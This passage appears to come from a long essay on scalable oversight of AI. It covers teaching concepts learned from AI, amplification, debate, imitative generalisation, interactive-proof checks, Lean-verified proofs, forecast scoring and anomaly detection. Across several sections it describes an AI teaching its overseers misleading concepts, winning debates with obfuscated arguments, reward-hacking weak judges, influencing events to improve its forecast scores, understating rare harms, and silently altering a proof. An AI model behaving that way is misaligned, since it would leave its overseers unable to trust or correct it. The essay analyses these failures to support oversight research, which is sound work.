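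In chess, people can test what AlphaZero teaches without relying on AlphaZero. If its bishop move were a mistake, other engines could search for a refutation, and players who copied the move would tend to lose. Schut and colleagues scored the grandmasters' moves against AlphaZero's own, which the researchers had good reason to trust because AlphaZero had a record of winning games. The overseers of the AI that studies memes have no such record to rely on. They might wait decades for the results of a campaign and still disagree about whether the results were good.

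It also matters who chooses the lessons. Researchers extracted the concepts from AlphaZero's network and used a mathematical rule to find positions that illustrated them, so AlphaZero did not decide what to teach. A language model that teaches through conversation does choose its examples, and what it knows about its students could help it mislead them as well as teach them. It might leave out cases that make a concept look bad, or teach a slightly different concept that makes its plans look attractive. The overseers would then judge its later answers by standards it had given them. A human simulator could pass every test that relied on those standards, because it would be predicting beliefs that the lessons had created.

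Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may suit high-stakes work with a deceptive one poorly. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, since a deceptive model would have to reconcile its explanations with what the alterations revealed. This might expose a lie, but it would not expose a worthless concept that the model applied consistently and explained sincerely.

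An honest and useful lesson can also leave people unable to judge the concept. After their lessons, the grandmasters still missed 27 of 51 puzzles. When a player disagrees with AlphaZero in such a position, either AlphaZero has made a mistake or she has not fully learned the concept. She can investigate by playing the position out, but an overseer in another field may have no similar way to check.

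### Which concepts are within reach, and at what cost

Teaching is most promising when a concept is close to what experts already know, has plenty of clear examples, and people can test it themselves once they have learned it. Strain 1 probably meets these conditions. Once the doctors knew what to look for, they could grow the bacteria, examine them under a microscope, and record which patients the medicine cured. If it cured those with strain 1 and none of those with strain 2, the doctors would have a reason independent of the AI to trust the distinction. Strain 1 would become a known-answer variable, which they could use to train and test a reporter the way researchers use the cheese.

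A concept helps much less if people can learn it but cannot test it independently. They can follow the AI's reasoning in its own terms and may notice contradictions, but they still have to trust that the concept is worth using.

Experts' time is a serious constraint. Kim reports that coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching players of this standard one new thing, and that she spent hours, if not days, trying to understand one of AlphaZero's concepts. If an AI relied on 1,000 new concepts and an expert needed a week to learn each, one person would need about 20 years to learn them all. Twenty people could divide the work and finish in a year, but each would know only 50 of the concepts, and there might be no one person who could judge a plan that used several of them. If some concepts depend on others, people also have to learn them in order, which limits how much time they can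 save by dividing the work. Developers could teach only the concepts behind the most important decisions, if they could tell which those were.

Lessons can also fail. Players did not improve on five of the 13 chess concepts, but each player had a fixed amount of time and only about four test puzzles per concept, so those five may still be learnable. Developers who have to decide on a plan before their experts have learned the concept behind it will need another way to judge the plan.

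## Building up human judgement in steps with AI help

Developers who can't wait for experts to learn a concept might give the judges AI help instead. In bootstrapped evaluation, engineers start with a weak model, A₁, whose answers they can check on their own. Once they trust it, they use it to look for mistakes in the answers of a slightly stronger model, A₂, which they could not check alone. If A₂ does well, the engineers and both models together judge A₃, and so on. Each new model is only slightly more capable than the strongest model helping to judge it, although A₂₀ may be far more capable than any of the engineers. This works only if every step preserves honesty and the chain at some point supplies understanding that the engineers lacked at the start.

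### Splitting questions into easier ones

In amplification, a person first answers questions that take a few minutes each, and a model A₁ learns to imitate the answers. The person then takes a harder question, splits it into ten easier ones, gives each to a copy of A₁ and combines the replies. A₂ learns to imitate this whole team. The person then consults ten copies of A₂ about a still harder question, and A₃ learns to imitate that team. If the imitation were perfect, A₂ would do the work of 11 people and A₆ the work of 111,111. Anyone who doubted an answer from A₆ could ask for the ten answers it relied on, then for the ten that any of those relied on.

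Building up human judgement in steps works only if hard questions split into parts that people can judge separately. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

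Splitting a question doesn't necessarily produce new concepts either. Suppose the doctors who know only "sick" and "well" form a tree of 111,111 colleagues to work out why a medicine cures some patients. They might compare thousands of records, notice that the cured patients drank from the same water source, and name that group, which would give them a new concept built from familiar parts. But they could also get the answer by copying a neural network's arithmetic, with each doctor doing one multiplication, and they would learn nothing from it.

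### Debate between two AIs

In a debate, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. Training rewards the AI that wins. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad answer, because the opponent earns reward for pointing it out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes only one step, a call to an outside library. The first AI cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

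Narrowing a dispute like this can save the judge a lot of work. If two debaters disagree about a calculation of about a million steps, and each round settles which half contains the mistake, 20 rounds leave the judge one step to check. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a theorem. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, debate with perfect play can answer any question in the class PSPACE, even if the judge has only polynomial time. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than that, however long the computation takes.

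Real debaters don't play perfectly, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which splits an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one range does, but to find out which, it would have to factor x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. It will probably challenge a range that has no factors, and lose. Barnes reported in 2020 that arguments like this had arisen in debate experiments without anyone planning them.

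### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it gains reward in proportion to the estimator's error, and if it is wrong, it loses reward. The debate continues on the chosen subclaim until the last round, when a human judgement replaces the estimates.

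Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same thing one level down, the error falls to 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

The estimator can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts, so an honest prover needs an argument that can survive some doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong. If a random quarter are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being among them and the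 majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% chances of error can add up to 10%.

The main theorem shows that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator, provided the prover can answer all its own subquestions. Even when the argument is unstable, an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward using computation comparable to the prover's. The method may therefore reject a correct but unstable argument, but it doesn't reward false ones. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability used in an earlier version of the theorem.

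However, the reward that separates honest from dishonest provers can be very small. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that, and the theorem's bound on its computation grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which here multiplies the bound by more than 16 million. The theorem also defines the human judgement in the last round as correct, so it gives no protection if people lack the concept they need for that judgement.

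### Debates with real judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people who start out with false beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and ran experiments with 507 people. In the main test, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements in three short turns. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. In consultancy, where a single AI argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

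The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would give 50%. When several people judged together and their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After a debate, people's accuracy on related questions that the debaters had not discussed also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be chance.

The results with AI judges matter more for a long chain, because AIs would do much of the judging in the upper steps. Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from debate for AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

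Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when debate will help an AI judge. In their version of debate, one AI solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker AI judges whether it is correct. For three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers who have some problems with known answers can test for these conditions before they add a link to the chain.

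Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares it with a procedure in which the two AIs work step by step toward a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format, but stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

These experiments did not train the debaters. Training rewards an AI for convincing its judge, so it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided,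 the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think it more important that accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, because developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

In early trials, the critics learned to write very long criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also kept critics from fully explaining subtle errors. They expect debate training to end in this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Someone who didn't know the correct answers might have concluded from the critics' success that most of the solutions were wrong.

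### Hypotheses that people can use

Amplification and debate usually give people a small piece of the problem to judge in terms they already understand. Imitative generalisation gives them a new idea to judge with. An AI searches for a written hypothesis, z, that people find plausible and that helps them predict known outcomes. It looks for the z with the highest value of

log Prior(z) + sum over all cases of log P(y | x, z).

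Prior(z) is how plausible people find the hypothesis z before they see how well it fits the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone who has read z assigns to the correct outcome y in case x. People then use the best hypothesis to judge cases whose outcomes nobody knows, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The search for the best hypothesis needs far more judgements than people have time to make, so models would also imitate people for most of the judgements in the search.

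Suppose the doctors have records of 100 sick patients who took the medicine, 75 of whom recovered, and preserved samples of their saliva. If the doctors believe the medicine works at random, the best they can do is give every patient a 75% chance of recovery. The AI proposes that patients recover if their saliva contains rod-shaped specks under a microscope, but not if the specks are round. With this rule, the doctors predict each patient's outcome with 95% confidence and are correct for 95 of the 100. The sum of the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes rises from about −56.2 to −19.9, so the outcomes are about 6 × 10¹⁵ times more likely under the AI's rule than under the random one. The doctors would reject the rule only if they had found it extraordinarily implausible beforehand. They now have the beginnings of the concept of a bacterial strain, and good evidence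 that it is useful.

A human simulator trained on the doctors' old opinions could not have given them this idea. But z could also be a neural network's arithmetic written out in full, which would improve people's predictions without helping them understand. Asking for plausible hypotheses should discourage this, but the best available hypothesis may be too long for anyone to read. People would then need amplification or debate to judge and apply it, and would also face those methods' problems.

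Known outcomes can't separate hypotheses that agree on all of them, as with the two reporters in the vault. Suppose the records contain nobody over 110, and one version of the hypothesis adds that patients over 110 recover regardless of their specks. Only the prior counts against that version. People can usually see that an arbitrary exception about age is implausible, but they would find this much harder if the exception were stated in a concept they had only just met.

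### Reapplying a method that always goes a little further

One might doubt that any such process could expand a limited set of human judgements into an unlimited one. An argument by contradiction makes this doubt more precise.

Suppose a question has a definite yes-or-no answer in every case under consideration, and people can answer it perfectly in an easy set of cases. Suppose also that a method uses these answers to produce a reporter with two guarantees. First, the reporter never outputs "yes" when the right answer is no, although it may output "no" when the right answer is yes. Second, it outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. In the vault, for example, the easy set might contain plans that use a single actuator, and the reporter might correctly confirm that the diamond is safe under some plan that uses two.

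The developers can add this new case to the easy set, because the guarantee makes its label as reliable as a human one, and then run the method again. A further assumption is that they can always find a predictor whose internal calculations contain what the next extension needs. If so, they can repeat the process until every case has an answer. A finite set of labels for simple plans would then yield correct answers about every conceivable plan.

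The argument's proponents find this unbelievable, because people have to decide what their concepts mean in unfamiliar situations, partly based on what they care about. For example, if a dog's body were turned into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. If the diamond were mirrored, its owner would lose nothing. A method that learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to know that mirroring a dog harms it, even though turning it around doesn't. Labels for simple factual questions don't seem to contain that information. The proponents conclude that no automatic method could have both guarantees, since it would have to understand human values either to extend a concept correctly or to know when to stop. They admit they have not proved this formally.

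Some critics reply that a method can keep improving forever without ever being able to answer every question. Suppose a program can classify essays of up to 100,000 characters, and each new version can also ignore one more blank space at the end. Each version handles essays that the last one couldn't, but none will ever handle a longer essay with no blank spaces at the end. The proponents accept this and suggest requiring each step to solve a certain share of the remaining cases.

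Other critics point out that the method's labels contain no information beyond what is in the original labels and the assumptions used to interpret them. The proponents agree, but reply that nobody knows how much information that is. If the original labels contain enough to settle every case, repeating the method might just be a slow way of working out what they imply.

Critics also object to including every case. The reporter could answer "ambiguous" about the mirrored dog and still be useful for the many plans where it is clear what it would mean for the diamond to be safe, even if people can't tell whether it is. The proponents doubt that a reporter could recognise the ambiguous cases without knowing what people value. But a planner needs only some clearly safe plans, so the reporter could be useful even if it rejected far more cases than necessary.

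The most practical objection is that no real reporter is perfectly reliable. If a method mislabels one case in 1,024 and adds about half a million cases one at a time, its chance of making no mistakes is less than one in 10²²². A method that becomes less confident the further it goes from the original labels avoids the paradox, and the proponents approve of that solution. A perfect guarantee is therefore very hard to believe, but a chain could still go a limited distance with a known risk of error. It could also go beyond the original labels if people make fresh judgements and observe new outcomes along the way.

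### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose a chain has 20 steps and each independently preserves honesty with probability 0.98. The whole chain then preserves it with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. About one chain in three would end with a dishonest AI, although each step looks quite safe by itself. For the whole chain to preserve honesty with probability 0.95, each step would need to preserve it with probability of about 0.9974.

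The steps may not fail independently, which could make the whole chain more or less likely to succeed. Suppose each of 20 steps fails 2% of the time. If one shared cause, such as a flaw in the training method, makes them all fail together, the chain succeeds 98% of the time. If their failures never overlap, at least one step fails 40% of the time, so the chain succeeds only 60% of the time. A shared cause therefore improves the chain's odds, but it makes extra checks less useful because every judge may miss the same errors.

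Developers would also have to estimate the 0.98 from the early steps, where people can still check the results, and later steps may be riskier. If the probability of success fell by half a percentage point at each step, from 98% at the first to 88.5% at the last, the chain would succeed only about 24% of the time. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games. Debate gave the best results for chains of overseers, but in every game the success rate fell as the AI under oversight grew stronger.

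If developers detected 80% of failed steps and repeated each of those until they no longer detected a failure, the 20-step chain would succeed much more often, about 92% of the time. To rely on this figure, they would need to know that they were catching 80%. The remaining failures would all be ones their check couldn't detect, and an AI that had already become dishonest might help to hide the next failure.

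Developers could multiply the probabilities without assuming independence if they knew each step's chance of success given everything that happened before it. In practice, they would need a lower limit on that chance that holds no matter what an earlier AI did.

### What makes a series of checks trustworthy

Zhang and colleagues work out such limits for a person who questions an AI about a single claim. They build on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In their main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement (for example, that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap), picks one at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict and the list has J requirements, a correctly performed check finds the conflict with probability at least 1/J,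 however persuasively the AI argues.

The theory needs three numbers for each check:

| Number | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| q | The highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check | The structure of the task, such as a random choice from a complete list |
| c | The lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly | Evidence about people, including when the AI tries to confuse them |
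| a | The lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer | Evidence about the AI |

A false claim then passes a check with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Each check it passes multiplies the evidence for it by 1/q̄, and the person accepts it when the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the AI does. If the claim is true and there is time for enough checks, the person accepts it with probability at least the product of a × c over all the checks. The rounds needn't be independent, because the limits must hold after any earlier conversation.

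These conditions are hard to meet even for the schedule. With 100 requirements, q is 0.99. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule, q̄ is 0.991 and the schedule must pass 332 checks. He would get about 33 of them wrong, and any of those mistakes might lead him to reject a good schedule, so his guaranteed chance of accepting a good one is practically zero.

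Some problems have much better checks. To test whether C is the product of two grids of numbers A and B, a person can multiply both C and A × B by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, without working out the whole product. A wrong C passes at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare running this check five times with doing the full multiplication by hand, for the same total effort. On their assumptions about how reliably people calculate, the five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. The full multiplication accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, above their 5% target. They have not measured how reliably people perform either task.

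Their simulations involved no people and did not use checks with known error rates, so they don't test the theorems. They do show what can happen when questions are too hard for the verifier. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. It accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers without a change, but only 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger pair of models did better on the same exam, accepting 74% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones.

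The theory covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and Zhang and colleagues state that their protocol does not elicit latent knowledge. Even an exact check, such as a computer's verification of a proof, doesn't show that the formal statement means what people intended. For a claim stated in an alien concept, people would usually have no way to find q, the chance that a check exposes a false claim, because they couldn't list what would have to be true. The organiser can list everything that a schedule without conflicts requires, but an AI's overseers can't do the same for its claim that a campaign is "stable" in a sense nobody understands.

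### Where a new concept can enter the chain

In amplification, a new concept can arise when someone combines several answers and names the pattern they form. People can accept the concept if they can trace its definition back to terms they already understand and check some of the observations behind it. If the definition is too long for one person to follow, people have to trust that the AI copies applied it correctly at every level.

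In a debate, either AI can introduce a concept at any point. An opponent that understands the concept can look for claims that contradict each other or known facts. If the dispute comes down to a fact the judge can check, such as which version of a library is installed, the concept has helped settle the question without the judge having to learn it. But if the two AIs still disagree about whether a campaign is "stable", a judge who lacks the concept can only choose the more convincing speaker. An opponent's failure to refute a concept is also weak evidence for it, since both AIs may have learned the same mistake.

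Imitative generalisation offers the clearest way for people to learn a new concept, because they read about it in the written hypothesis and see whether it improves their predictions. The doctors came to trust the specks because the specks correctly predicted recoveries that the doctors could look up. This is good evidence that the concept works for patients like those in the records. If the doctors used it for a different disease, they would again be extrapolating from cases with known answers to cases without them.

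A concept may also enter much higher in the chain, where people never see it. Suppose A₇ is the first model to use the principles about memes, and A₆ approves because the principles correctly predict several public surveys. A₈ then uses them to recommend a campaign. The engineers at the bottom can understand the recommendation and the survey results, but not the idea that connects them. They would have to trust that A₆ recognised a sound concept, that A₅ judged A₆ correctly, and so on down to the answers they checked themselves. Those answers may have shown that A₁ was honest, but they contained no information about memes.

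The engineers could strengthen this link by requiring A₇ to predict the results of new surveys before they let A₈ rely on A₇'s principles. They would choose the questions and compare the results with the predictions themselves. But these surveys could not show whether the principles were right about effects decades away.

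## Judging effects without understanding the concept

The engineers could test A₇'s principles about memes on new surveys without learning the principles. This is partial evaluation, which means judging only the aspects or effects of an AI's idea that people can check. A debate may reach such a check after a long argument, but people can also start with the check and leave the concept unexplained.

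### Proofs that nobody follows

In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a basic rule of logic, so a program can check the steps without understanding the ideas behind them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the most popular of these programs among mathematicians, and its library Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems. An AI can use any concept in the steps of a Lean proof, and people have to understand only the statement being proved.

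On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, far too much for any human to digest (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

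The communities gave four reasons. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Using several matters because a single checker may have a bug that an AI rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit.

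Mathematicians can now rely on the Riemann Hypothesis in other work, although they still have to explain the new ideas in the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he had released the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

The evidence is more mixed for the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October with its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that it produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the project's repository as stating that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI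 withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. But having code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked, as Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He counts 290 results with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run the remaining tests on the other results, though Buzzard had no reason to think those results would fail.

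If a result has no Lean proof, its reliability still depends on people who can follow it. A number theorist found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. In late November, nobody had finished checking it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

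Buzzard gives a small example of how a formal statement can go wrong. Someone writes in Lean that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, so nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous, because the statement could then be easy to prove.

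A person who knows Lean can spot the missing condition by reading two lines, but other statements need far more reading. In November, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so, which suggests that the machine check was stricter than the human ones. But about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded.

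An alien concept would cause trouble in long definitions. The checker would still check proof steps that used the concept, but if the theorem itself were about the concept, people could learn that the theorem was true without knowing what it meant.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof of it, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A user who saw Lean accept it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

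They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. To bound a certain function, the written proof uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean code uses five. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI has said its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably correct, but people who want to learn the AI's new ideas will read the written version, which Lean has not checked.

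Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so experts can still check one short statement, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis.

Outside mathematics, a formal statement is usually only a model of what people care about. Suppose engineers prove that the SmartVault's control program never opens the door without the owner's code. The proof relies on their description of the door and the computer. A thief can still cut through the wall, and the attack on the vault's transistors would break the assumption that the computer's memory keeps what the program writes there. Nobody has a description of society precise enough to begin proving that a campaign will do no lasting harm.

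### Scoring predictions when the outcome arrives

If people can't prove a claim about the future, they can sometimes wait to see whether it comes true. The outcome then gives them a known answer, though only after a delay.

Suppose the AI that studies memes forecasts whether each of four measures will gain public support by the end of the year, with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 30% and 10%. Surveys then show that the two likelier measures gained support and the other two did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0:

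[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²] / 4 = 0.0375.

A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. If the measure with the 80% forecast had failed, the AI's score would have been 0.1875. Four forecasts prove little, but after several hundred good ones people would have solid evidence that the AI's principles correspond to something real, even without learning what those principles are.

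The score also encourages honesty. If the AI believes that an event has probability q and reports p, its expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The AI can affect only the squared term, so it does best by reporting exactly what it believes. Reporting 90% when it believes 70% would worsen its expected score by 0.04. Developers can therefore reward honest reports about questions that nobody can answer yet. But as with the auction that Friedl and colleagues discuss, this works only if the AI already wants the reward, which here is a good score.

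An AI that can influence events has another way to improve its score. If public opinion on a measure is evenly balanced, the best honest forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. An AI that ran a campaign to decide the result could forecast it with near certainty and score close to 0. People could reduce this risk by keeping the forecasts secret and giving the AI no part in events, but then they couldn't use the forecasts to make decisions.

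Choosing plans by their forecasts also leaves gaps in the record of how accurate those forecasts are. If the AI forecasts that a plan will cause harm and people reject it, they never find out whether the forecast was right. An AI could therefore block any plan by forecasting harm, without lowering its accuracy score. People could occasionally test a rejected plan by carrying it out, but they could hardly test one that might be disastrous.

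### Harms that come too late or never show

The Brier score gives little protection against rare, irreversible harms. Suppose a kind of plan has a 5% chance of doing permanent damage, and the AI knows this but reports 1%. The false report worsens its expected score by only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 per plan.

People would also need to carry out many plans to notice that the forecasts were wrong. Across 60 independent plans of this kind, the chance of seeing no damage would be 55% if each plan had a 1% risk, and 4.6% if each had a 5% risk. Sixty harmless plans would therefore be fairly good evidence for the lower figure. But if the true risk is 5%, people running this test have a 95% chance of suffering permanent damage at least once, so they would learn of the error through the harm they wanted to avoid.

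Smaller trials and early warning signs can help. A medicine's effect on ten volunteers may show a danger before millions take it. This works when harm grows with scale or builds up gradually. But people still need some understanding of the medicine to know which warning signs to look for.

Other harms never appear in the record. If the question is whether the vault's camera will show a diamond next year, "yes" is the correct forecast even if a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake. The same is true if the question is whether the owner will believe the diamond is there. People can score forecasts only against what someone eventually observes, and a campaign might change their standards so that they record its harm as a success.

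### Noticing an unfamiliar reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines the AI's internal activity instead of waiting for results. People begin with trusted cases, in which they are confident that an output is good for the reason they think it is. They record the AI's internal activity in those cases and model its normal pattern. The detector then flags later cases in which the same output appears with a different pattern behind it. In the vault, the predicted video normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond on the pedestal. If it shows one because of a screen in front of the camera, the picture is the same but the predictor's calculations should differ.

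A simple detector might use two internal measurements, x and y, that the researchers have scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of r = 0.9. The detector can measure how unusual a case is by

d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

If both measurements are 2, d² is about 4. If one is 2 and the other is −2, d² is 80. Each measurement is equally far from average in both cases, but the second combination breaks the usual pattern. One measurement might track the diamond and the other its picture. The researchers don't need to know which is which, or what either represents, which makes the method attractive for alien concepts.

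Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector of this general type to their "quirky" models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a wide range of internal features and scoring rules on such models. Detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They conclude that the technique may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

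Even a good detector would produce many false alarms if tampering were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 plans involve tampering, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag 95 plans with tampering and 4,995 without. People might cope with the false alarms by discarding every flagged plan, since about 95,000 would remain.

But the discarded plans might include the ones that people most wanted. Suppose all of a medical AI's trusted cases involve two strains of bacteria, and it then discovers a third. It recommends a familiar medicine for a new reason, and the detector flags the recommendation just as it would flag a deception. The flag shows only that the reason is unfamiliar, and people can't tell whether the reason is good by examining a concept they don't understand. They could try the medicine and add the case to the trusted set if the patient recovers, but they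 would again be judging by outcomes. If the AI's whole way of thinking changes, nearly everything it does may look anomalous.

The detector could also make the opposite error and miss real tampering. If some of the trusted cases involved tampering that nobody noticed, the detector would treat it as normal. The detector also has to examine the predictor, because a reporter that simulates people works the same way during a perfect theft as in ordinary cases.

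### Caring through properties people can comprehend

A more ambitious proposal is to make the checkable effects cover everything that matters. It assumes that people can care only about things they can at least partly comprehend. If so, they could express care about something incomprehensible as care about the properties of it that they can comprehend. For example, a person who knows nothing about atoms can still want a diamond to stay in one piece, which gives an AI that models the world in terms of atoms something definite to protect.

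The proposal would have the AI build its concepts in a special language that lets people measure how hard each concept is for humans to comprehend and to influence. The AI would then have to achieve its goals through concepts that are easy enough. For example, to change someone's mood, it could let him notice a pink car, because people understand how seeing an object can affect them, but it could not use a pink car that affects him subliminally in a way nobody could follow.

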